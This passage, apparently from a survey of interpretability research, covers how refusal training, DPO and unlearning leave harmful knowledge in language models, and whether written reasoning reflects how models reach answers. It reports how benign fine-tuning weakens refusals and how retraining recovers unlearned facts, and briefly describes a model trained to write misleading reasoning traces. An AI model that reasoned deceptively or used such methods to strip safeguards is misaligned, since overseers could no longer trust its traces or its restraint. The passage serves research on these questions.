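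The refusal direction changed much more. The base model's version had a very low cosine similarity with the others. Du and colleagues also added each direction to Llama models as they processed harmless requests, and counted how often the models refused:

| Source of the direction | Refusals by the SFT model | Refusals by the Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1% | 0% |
| Base model | 85% | 8% |
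| SFT model | 100% | 98% |
| Instruct model | – | 100% |

Du and colleagues conclude that training changes the refusal direction and that the base model's version transfers poorly. That holds for the Instruct model, but the base direction reaches 85% in the SFT model, which is hardly poor transfer. The two trained models come from separate training runs on different data, so the gap between them can't be attributed to the stages that follow SFT. Even so, the SFT model's direction works almost perfectly in the Instruct model.

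Some of the mismatch may also reflect a poor estimate of the base model's direction. That model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and adding the direction to its own hidden states made it refuse just 59% of harmless ones. Joad and colleagues interpret earlier experiments on base models as a sign that fine-tuning amplifies existing refusal circuitry. Du and colleagues' figures don't rule that out. They identified refusals by phrases such as "I can't" at the start of a reply, which would miss other ways of declining.

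Differences in entropy neurons do not explain why trained models differ from base models in confidence. These neurons, found in the last layer, adjust how evenly the model spreads its probabilities while leaving the ranking of tokens almost unchanged. The base and trained models tested had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar weights.

### Toxic components that stay in place

Work on offensive language shows in more detail how a behaviour can disappear while the parts that produce it remain. The training method here was direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, a preferred one $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$. With $p_0$ for the starting model and $\sigma$ for a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the loss is

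$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

The loss falls when the preferred reply gains more probability, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, applied DPO to GPT-2 medium using pairs of toxic and non-toxic text. An MLP layer's output is the sum $\sum_i m_i v_i$, where $v_i$ is a fixed vector for neuron $i$ and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. The researchers trained a probe to detect toxicity and looked for neurons whose vectors pointed in a similar direction to the probe's. Many of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

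Lee and colleagues found that DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed the vectors through which certain neurons promote toxic text. Small changes across the earlier layers had shifted the hidden states so that they activated these neurons less. When the researchers made seven of the neurons ten times more sensitive, the score rose to 0.458. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it. The conference version of their paper also covers Llama2-7b.

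*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-authored, disputes part of this explanation. If DPO works by quieting the toxic neurons, then quieting them alone should reproduce most of its effect. In four models, the researchers set the activations of 256 toxic neurons to their post-DPO values and left the rest of the network unchanged. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241.

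The rest of the effect came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, about half of them pushed less towards toxicity and the rest pushed more. Setting the first half to their post-DPO values lowered the Llama score to 0.278. This group included many neurons that work against toxicity and had become more active. So although Lee and colleagues' experiment with seven neurons shows that the old components could still produce toxic text, making those components less active was a minor part of how DPO worked. Both studies found that the individual weights had barely changed.

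### Wrappers

The idea that fine-tuning leaves an ability intact and adds a thin layer over it comes from experiments on tasks simple enough for researchers to know what the network should compute. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small networks to count letters in a string, mostly the letter "a", then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could get the right answer by counting "a" as before and adding one.

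This is roughly what happened at low learning rates. After Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the networks could count "a" again and got worse at counting "b". A probe could also still recover the number of "a"s from the hidden states. The researchers call the added step a wrapper.

They found similar persistence in models that write short stories. They trained these models to stop using plot twists, then trained them to use twists again. At the start of this second round, one model used twists in 12% of its stories, as did a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps, the first model used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%, so the first model had probably kept something that helped it relearn them.

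Whether a wrapper forms depends on the training. With higher learning rates, probes recovered less of the original ability in some of the networks. When the learning rate was higher and the data offered no shortcut, the attention patterns changed too. Lee and colleagues note that training made small changes across many layers of their model instead of one local change, and suggest that the difference may come from the KL penalty built into DPO.

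### Can a small change affect more than the words?

These studies measure how small the change is by the number of token positions where predictions change, the number of dimensions that control refusal, how much the weights change, or the number of neurons to delete. None of these measures shows how much of a model's behaviour depends on the change.

In the version of the two-number model that responds to harm, say the later layer refuses whenever $w$ times the harm number exceeds 0.5, and every harmful request scores 1 on that number. If training moves $w$ from 0.45 to 0.55, the model goes from answering every harmful request to refusing every one. This small change to a single weight leaves the representation of harm unchanged but makes the refusal depend on it. An equally small change to the weight on the "poison" number would have made the refusal depend on that word instead.

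A small change in a model's weights is evidence against some stronger claims, such as that the model has lost all its knowledge of chemistry or learned an entirely new way to reason about danger. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, accepts that the evidence fits the shallow view in selected models and settings, but says this does not establish that training affects only style or that the circuits for reasoning always stay the same. Jain and colleagues' counting network is an intermediate case, because its small wrapper left the old ability intact but changed the calculation behind the answer. The new calculation gave wrong answers on any string where the number of "b"s was not one more than the number of "a"s.

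## Does harmful knowledge remain behind a refusal?

Jain and colleagues' counting network kept its old ability behind a wrapper, and a refusal may hide harmful knowledge in a similar way. The poison-gas model might still recognise the request as harmful, store the chemistry, or be able to combine the facts into a procedure. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others, because a model could recognise a harmful request without knowing the chemistry, or know the reactions without being able to plan a synthesis.

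### Recognising a harmful request

After a user's request, the chat template adds a few tokens that hand the turn to the assistant, and the model processes these before it replies. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether models that refuse harmful requests also represent the harm itself. They compared hidden states at the request's last token with those at the template's last token.

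At each position, they located the harmful requests that the model had refused and the harmless ones it had answered. Then they compared the requests it had mishandled with both groups. A harmful request that the model had answered resembled the harmful group at the request's last token, but the answered group at the template's last token. Harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern.

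The difference between the two groups at the request's last token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1, yet adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, the researchers set up a test in which recognising harm and refusing call for different words. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No".

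When asked whether a request to make a cake could cause harm, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, Zhao and colleagues show in their slides that adding the refusal direction changed "Certainly" to "No". If that direction made the model treat the request as more harmful, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". The refusal direction makes the wording of a refusal more likely, even where that wording denies that a bomb could cause harm, while the harmfulness direction changes how the model classifies the request. This is evidence on the second of the four tests, because the researchers changed the hidden states and the answers changed as a result.

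Zhao and colleagues also report that fine-tuning models to comply with harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. A much larger study has since tested whether the same is true of fine-tuning on harmless data.

### When refusals weaken

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, studied what happens to a model's recognition of harmful requests when fine-tuning on harmless data makes it stop refusing them. This resembles the case of the customer who fine-tuned the poison-gas model on harmless questions.

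In one example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After a short fine-tune on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, it began to lay out a plan. After an equally short fine-tune on school mathematics problems, it still refused. The everyday instructions may have erased the model's distinction between harmful and harmless requests, or the model may still distinguish them but refuse less often. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases.

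To separate these explanations, the researchers fitted linear probes on each original chat model, one per layer at each of the two positions. They trained the probes on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests and tested them on another 288 of each. They then applied the probes to the fine-tuned models without refitting them, because a newly fitted probe would show only that the information was still somewhere in the hidden state, not whether it was still where the original model had it.

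Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned models by training eight chat models, from five families and with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on harmless datasets. They made 120 of them by training each chat model three times on each of five datasets using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and the other 18 by updating every weight of two of the chat models on three of the datasets. They counted a fine-tune as weakening refusal if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138.

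Their main measure, retention, starts from how far apart a probe's scores for the two kinds of request are, relative to their spread $s$:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose harmful requests average 5 on a probe and harmless ones −5, with a spread of 2, so that $d' = 5$. If fine-tuning lowers the harmful average to 0 and raises the spread to 2.6, $d'$ falls to about 1.9 and retention is 0.38. A retention of 1 means the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before. Each model's retention is the median over layers in the second half of the network, excluding the last few.

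Retention at the request's last token was between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Median retention at the template's last token was 0.38 where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had held. The table gives medians for the main probe and some of the checks.

| Probe | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
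|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Probe refitted on each fine-tuned model | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen probe, requests from other sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The change at the template's last token closely follows the change in behaviour. Within each of the eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal had lower retention at this token than every fine-tune that did not. The same pattern holds for individual requests. On a scale where the original model's harmless requests average 0 and its harmful ones average 1, the requests that a fine-tuned model complied with had fallen to a median of 0.39 at this token, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the request's last token, the ones it complied with were still at 0.95.

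At the template's last token, the probe still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones almost perfectly. The gap between their scores had shrunk, so the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models with weakened refusal. The refitted probe recovered part of the loss, which means some of the information had moved to a different direction.

The last row of the table is a control, a probe for request length. Fine-tuning also disturbed this probe at the template's last token, so some of the change there is unrelated to harm. But the control separated the weakened fine-tunes from the others in only two of the eight models.

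### What the probes leave open

A model does not necessarily use information that can be decoded from its hidden states. Cao and colleagues did not intervene on those states and make no causal claim about either position, so the change at the template's last token may cause the weaker refusals or merely accompany them.

The near-perfect scores partly reflect the choice of requests. The harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which may differ in style as well as in harm. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and retention at the request's last token fell to 0.84 where refusal had weakened. At their original thresholds, the probes at that position caught only 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests. The contrast between the two positions still holds in these checks, but what remains at the request's last token is not fully intact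 for unfamiliar requests.

The results also do not show how refusal training affects the model's ability to recognize harm. The distinction between harmful and harmless text could persist after a refusal without having existed before refusal training. Cao and colleagues cite other work that found that harmfulness can already be decoded from base models, which fits the idea that refusal training links a response to a distinction the model has already learned. If so, developers might make refusals more robust by strengthening that link. *HARC* (2026) presents a fine-tuning method that does this by coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions in both the prompt and the response.

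In an appendix, Cao and colleagues repeat the LoRA experiments on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At the request's last token, retention was 1.01 to 1.04 in all 15 fine-tunes. At the template's last token, where this model starts its written reasoning, retention was 0.60 to 0.70 after fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, 0.80 to 0.89 after mathematics problems and 0.97 to 1.03 after medical questions. The probes show the same pattern as before, but it can't be matched to a change in refusal. The original model's final answers already complied with 44% of harmful requests, and after fine-tuning on the instruction datasets the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning, so its answers before and after weren't comparable.

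### Facts that unlearning leaves behind

The same fine-tunes also hint that harmful factual knowledge remains behind a refusal. Ordinary instructions and answers don't explain how to commit crimes, so whatever the models wrote when they complied with harmful requests must have come mostly from earlier training. But each reply stopped after 128 tokens, and the language models that judged the replies counted any substantive attempt as full compliance, even if the facts were wrong.

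Better evidence comes from machine unlearning, which is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. If facts remain in a model after unlearning, they very probably also remain after refusal training, which does not try to remove any.

If researchers retrain a model on facts it was made to forget and it then recalls them, they may simply have taught it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of major twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. If the model recalls that fifth, those facts must have still been in its weights after unlearning.

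Deeb and Roger compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on held-out facts}}$$

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with all three methods, so they had mostly hidden the facts. One method raised the loss on the unwanted facts, another trained the model on wrong answers, and the third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), disrupted the hidden states directly.

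In one exception, the researchers taught the model random birthdays through fine-tuning before applying unlearning, and two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. Facts from a brief fine-tune may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more effective than it is. A low recovery rate is also weaker evidence that facts were removed than a high rate is that they remain, because the facts might still be in the model, each hidden in a separate way that this retraining does not undo.

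Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, looked for leftover facts in the hidden states instead. They start from a property of the softmax function. Let $W$ be the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits, and suppose some direction $v$ raises every logit by the same amount $\lambda$. If the model stores a fact by adding $s$ units of $v$ to its hidden state, the output probabilities are

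$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W(h + s v)\big) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + s\lambda\mathbf{1}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh)$$

The fact is fully present in the hidden state but has no effect on the next token. This proves only that hidden states can hold information that doesn't appear in the output. To test whether this happens in real models, the researchers trained a small decoder at each layer to generate answers directly from the hidden states.

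After unlearning, Llama 2 7B gave 2004 as the year of a celebrity's stag party, but the decoder at layer 28 produced the correct year, 2005. Across three benchmarks, the decoders often recovered material that no longer appeared in the models' own outputs. Simpler tests can miss this material. RMU looks successful on linear probes and multiple-choice questions, but when the decoder generated free text, it recovered more after RMU than after some other unlearning methods.

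A trained decoder can pick up patterns from its own training examples, so its score needs to be compared with its score on a model that never learned the material. But retraining the whole model gave a similar result. On a set of news articles, one method cut a score for word-for-word recall from 56.3 to 0.3, and a little retraining on part of the material brought it back to 41.5. With Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, which penalises whatever the decoders can recover, the score after retraining was 26.8, an improvement but still far from complete removal.

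Some methods move the hidden states in a targeted way. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) reports that its method shifted hidden states 5.9 times as far for prompts about the unlearned subject as for ordinary prompts. The method therefore changes more than the model's wording, but a shift in hidden states doesn't show that the knowledge was removed. In Cao and colleagues' models with weakened refusal, hidden states at the request's last token moved by about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, yet the probes worked as well as before.

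Erasing unwanted information can also erase useful information. In a toy model from *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), the network stores two features in opposite directions along the same axis, so removing the axis deletes both the unwanted feature and the useful one. Training that must preserve the useful feature therefore favors suppressing the unwanted one at the output. In a language model, the chemistry behind a poison may overlap in this way with the chemistry behind a safety warning. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, no existing method reliably makes a model equivalent to one trained without the unwanted data.

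### Identical outputs from different networks

Unlearning might fail only because it changes the outputs imperfectly. To test this, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. The English-only model's outputs served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's token probabilities on both languages, until the two models' outputs almost matched.

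The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it, even though it had been trained to match that model's outputs. This suggests that outputs don't determine what a model knows. The researchers also trained a third network, with random starting weights, to reproduce the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Since both imitators had the same target, the difference between them must come from their starting weights.

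This is the clearest evidence that training on outputs can make a model behave as if it lacked an ability while leaving much of that ability intact. The models had only 100 million parameters, but the comparison is unusually clean.

One possible remedy is distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's outputs. Many developers already use it to make cheaper models. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled the result into a network with random weights. The new network learned the permitted material from the first model's outputs, but it did not inherit the weights where the forbidden material could survive. It was much slower than the first model to relearn that material, which the first model had only suppressed.

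Training a network from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the old one. With $\theta$ for the unlearned model's weights and $N$ for random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

and distillation then repairs it. A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the old network, which makes the unlearning sturdier and the repair slower. At the strongest setting in the small experiments, the result resisted relearning as well as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

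The method worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, which Google pretrained. It made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, equal to 0.015% of its original training text.

### Models that never learned the facts

Models pretrained on filtered data help show how a model behaves when it lacks harmful knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on unfiltered data. For the others, they removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining set. They then tested the models with biology questions that experts consider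 a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that shows no options, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. Filtering did not reduce the models' general knowledge.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises later work, including a study by Rathi and Radford in which undoing the filtering took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning compute.

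In a second experiment, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text instead of biology. The filtered models' scores stayed the same. In an unfiltered model protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles hidden states on harmful text, the hazardous knowledge quickly came back. Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught the model so much specialised biology, so circuit breaking had probably left most of that knowledge in the weights.

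Teaching false facts did not work as a substitute for filtering. The researchers had another model rewrite the biology documents to include errors, then mixed them into the last stage of pretraining. Adding these documents did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even incorrect biology helped the models exploit patterns in the test questions.

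### The ability to reason with the facts

There is much less evidence about reasoning. The most direct result comes from the second half of Lee, Foote and colleagues' experiment, where the unwanted ability was multiplication and division. A model that had once had this skill relearned it much faster than a model that had never had it could learn it, even after the first model's outputs had matched those of a model that knew only addition and subtraction. So a skill can remain in a model after it disappears from the outputs, at least when the skill is simple arithmetic and the model is small.

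Arditi and colleagues found that models kept their school mathematics scores after losing the refusal direction, which shows that general reasoning does not depend on refusal. Those scores do not measure whether a model can plan a dangerous synthesis.

O'Brien and colleagues addressed that question more directly by supplying the missing facts in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested each model with and without the relevant abstract. The models trained on filtered data did well with the abstract, so they could still use the kind of facts that filtering had removed. Circuit breaking suppressed this use, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with access to the abstracts.

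The researchers designed these questions to be trivial for a non-expert who has the abstract, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. Questions that required combining several facts, noticing a missing step or correcting a failed procedure would test reasoning better. The standard tests of hazardous knowledge don't measure reasoning either. O'Brien and colleagues describe theirs as a measure of factual knowledge. Deeb and Roger removed questions that called for skill, because their method requires that knowing one fact doesn't help a model answer questions about another. They say it can't test coding, for example, because practice on some programming problems helps with the rest.

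To test whether refusal training affects reasoning, an experiment could compare a model before and after the training on problems that need several steps, with all the facts supplied. The problems could be harmless but have the same structure as dangerous ones. Without such results, we can only infer the answer from other kinds of evidence. Even stronger interventions left facts and simple skills intact, so it is reasonable to expect that refusal training leaves the ability to reason intact too.

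### Is a refusal enough?

A developer could accept all of this and reply that refusal training is meant to keep users from getting dangerous help, not to erase knowledge, and that a model may need knowledge of dangers to recognise them.

Whether a refusal is enough depends on who can change the model. If people can use it only through a company's website, they can't retrain it, and the company can add filters and monitoring, so a refusal that holds up against clever prompts may be enough. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety doesn't strictly require removing the information, but they add that resistance to clever prompts is hard to measure and that researchers tend to overestimate it. If the weights are public, people can retrain the model to recover the knowledge that remains. A company that keeps the weights private still takes a risk if it lets customers fine-tune the model, because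 even harmless data can weaken refusals, as Cao and colleagues showed in 84 models.

Some evidence supports the second part of the reply, that recognition requires knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies in which developers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, models pretrained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to manipulate than models pretrained on unfiltered data. Those studies suggested that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

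O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to propensities, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests, and not to precise scientific facts. Their distinction is plausible. A model can refuse a request for a nerve agent without knowing how to make one. It needs to know that nerve agents kill people, which it could learn from a newspaper. The detailed knowledge may have other benefits, such as helping legitimate researchers, but helping the model recognize harmful requests is a weak reason to keep it.

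However, the researchers did not test whether their filtered models could still recognise dangerous requests. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so there were no refusals to measure. The researchers have released both the filtered and unfiltered versions, so someone could give both the same refusal training and compare how well each separates dangerous biology requests from harmless ones, in its hidden states and in its replies. If the filtered model did as well, a developer could remove the detailed facts without making refusals less reliable.

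## Does written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

The experiments on leftover knowledge needed access to a model's hidden states or weights. A reasoning model's trace seems easier to examine. Suppose that after refusal training, the poison-gas model writes a trace mentioning that the gas could kill someone. If traces reflect the computation behind the answer, training has changed how the model handles the request. But the model could also have learned to write that sentence just as it learned to write the apology, in which case the trace is little evidence of such a change.

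Written reasoning can mislead by leaving out something that influenced the answer, or by including steps that didn't influence it. Researchers have tested for both since at least 2023.

### Planted cues and damaged traces

A researcher can look for omissions by planting an influence and checking whether the trace mentions it. For example, the prompt might include ten solved multiple-choice questions whose correct option is always A. If the model then picks A more often on new questions, the pattern affected its answers, and a complete account would mention it. Turpin and colleagues studied hidden influences of this kind in 2023. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) summarises their finding that models write plausible explanations that omit the feature behind the answer.

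This kind of test is convincing because the researcher knows the cause in advance. But it covers only the causes someone thought to plant, and a trace that omits the cue may still contain steps the model needed.

Researchers can look for written steps that a model doesn't use by cutting or altering its reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used this method. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. A researcher can cut the reasoning after 340 and ask for the answer, or change 68 to 78 and see whether the answer becomes 418. If the model still answers 408, it probably did not rely on the written step, although it may have noticed the error and corrected it without comment. Lanham and colleagues found that how much answers depend on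 the written reasoning varies with the task and the size of the model.

Neither test shows when the answer took shape inside the model. For that, researchers have to follow the hidden states while the model writes.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The paper calls reasoning performative when a model is already confident of its final answer but keeps writing as if still working it out.

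The models answered multiple-choice questions from two tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each trace, the researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, in three ways:

- An attention probe used the hidden states of all the tokens so far.
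- For a forced answer, they cut the trace at that point and made the model choose an option immediately.
- A text reader, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the trace so far. It named an option if the trace had settled on one and otherwise replied "N/A".

An ordinary linear probe on a single token's hidden state performed close to chance, probably because only some tokens carry information about the answer. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight. In its simplest form, with $h_i$ for the hidden state at token $i$ and a learned vector $q$ and matrix $W$, its prediction after $t$ tokens is

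$$\hat p_t = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(W \sum_{i \le t} a_i h_i\Big), \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_i}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{q \cdot h_j}}$$

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start of the trace, while the text reader reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rises over the trace. If the probe's accuracy rises from 90% to 95% while the text reader's rises from 10% to 95%, the slopes are 0.05 and 0.85, and the gap is 0.80. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is zero.

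| Model and test | Probe vs. text reader | Forced answer vs. text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The two tests differ much more clearly for R1 than for gpt-oss, whose gap on the harder test is still about half its gap on MMLU. The gpt-oss figures are also noisier because the model writes fewer reasoning steps. For both models, the measure doesn't capture a constant gap between the probe and the text reader. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead throughout would score zero, so R1's 0.012 means that the two improved at about the same rate, not that the text revealed everything the probe could detect.

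Two of R1's traces show the difference. When R1 was asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B over 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times. When R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it first followed the rules of Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the matching answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both its written answer and the probe's prediction changed to a new answer.

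Difficulty probably matters because, as Korbak and colleagues argue, a model can recall a fact in its hidden states, but a long series of dependent steps has to run through the text. What counts as difficult depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller models (1.5 to 32 billion parameters) trained on R1's outputs. In the first half of the trace, the probe's lead over the text reader was smaller for these models than for R1. If that pattern holds, a small model's trace may reveal a lot about how it answers a question, while a larger model's trace reveals much less about how it answers the same one.

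Even on hard questions, much of the text may be unnecessary. On GPQA-Diamond, the researchers stopped R1 once the probe reached 80% confidence and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This kept 97% of the accuracy with half the tokens. On MMLU, a 95% threshold kept the same share of the accuracy with 68% fewer tokens.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that rewarding outcomes contributes to this. A reward for correct answers favours relevant, mostly true text, but it doesn't encourage a model to be brief or to disclose that it already has an answer. This fits the policy gradient described earlier, which gives every token of a successful trace the same advantage, including any written after the model settled on its answer. But the experiments did not vary the reward, so they don't test this explanation.

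### Backtracking

Reasoning models often write "wait" or something similar and go back over a step. If they did this just as often when their confidence in an answer was already very high, it would be strong evidence that the rechecking is not part of how they reach the answer.

To check, Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. They had a language model label every step where the trace backtracked, reconsidered something or reported a sudden realisation. These made up 2.0% of steps in the highly confident traces and 4.5% in the others. They write in the abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but the rate in the confident traces was only a little under half the rate in the others, which does not support wording that strong. Backtracking is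 a sign of uncertainty in a trace as a whole, but not a very reliable one.

Written reasoning is even less informative about when a model changes course. On MMLU, R1 reconsidered in writing about twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's prediction as it did elsewhere, but it showed no such pattern on GPQA-Diamond. In gpt-oss, the written reconsideration seemed to come before the shift, so writing it may have helped cause the change. The results also depended heavily on how many steps the researchers counted as "after", so the researchers draw no general conclusion about timing.

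Training can change how a model uses these phrases. Baherwani and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-235B for answering correctly after writing traces that misled its untrained version. The model learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then add spurious reasoning towards a wrong conclusion. It used the word to mark the answer before it, so a reader who took "wait" as a sign of real doubt in these traces would have been wrong.

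### How often the text lags behind

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same mismatch in nine open models on seven tests. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output matrix to hidden states from earlier layers to see which token those states already make most likely. At each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the trace. The two checks gave the same result on 61.9% of steps on average.

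Li and colleagues found that 58.0% of the mismatches their detectors flagged were steps where the internal signal had settled but the written reasoning continued. When they replaced the text at such steps with other text, final-answer accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. This is better evidence than their observation that the favoured answer never changed during these steps, because they had selected the steps for their stable signal.

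The 61.9% measures timing, not the share of reasoning that the text carries, and a step where the answer is missing from both the hidden states and the trace counts as agreement. The scores also vary widely in ways that are hard to explain by reasoning alone. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897.

Agreement varied widely between tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, it was between 0.695 and 0.812 for all nine models, which fits what Boppana and colleagues found for R1. On ProsQA, a planning test, no model got above 0.365. Li and colleagues also report that agreement tended to be lower where writing out the reasoning helped accuracy most. This complicates the idea that models write faithful traces whenever they need them. A trace that helps a model settle on an answer may continue for many more steps, and it would then score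 badly on timing even though it was useful.

In three of the comparisons, Li and colleagues paired a Qwen2.5 model with a version that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Average agreement between the text and the internal signal fell from 0.724 to 0.719 in the smallest pair, rose from 0.501 to 0.557 in the next, and fell from 0.663 to 0.557 in the largest. Learning to write long reasoning traces did not consistently raise or lower this agreement.

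### The next word or the final answer?

All of this depends on what the probes detect. Just before a model writes "Paris", its hidden state must contain the information needed to produce that word. If Paris is also the final answer, a probe that predicts "Paris" may be detecting the upcoming word rather than a decision. To separate these possibilities, Han and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict the next candidate answer the trace would name and the other to predict the final answer.

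The researchers used artificial puzzles in which the model must find which of several candidates satisfies a chain of rules. The main model was Qwen3.5-4B with its thinking mode off, so it wrote its reasoning as ordinary text. In correct solutions, they found the first point where the model was about to name a wrong candidate, or distractor, before it had mentioned the right one.

| Model | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
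|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

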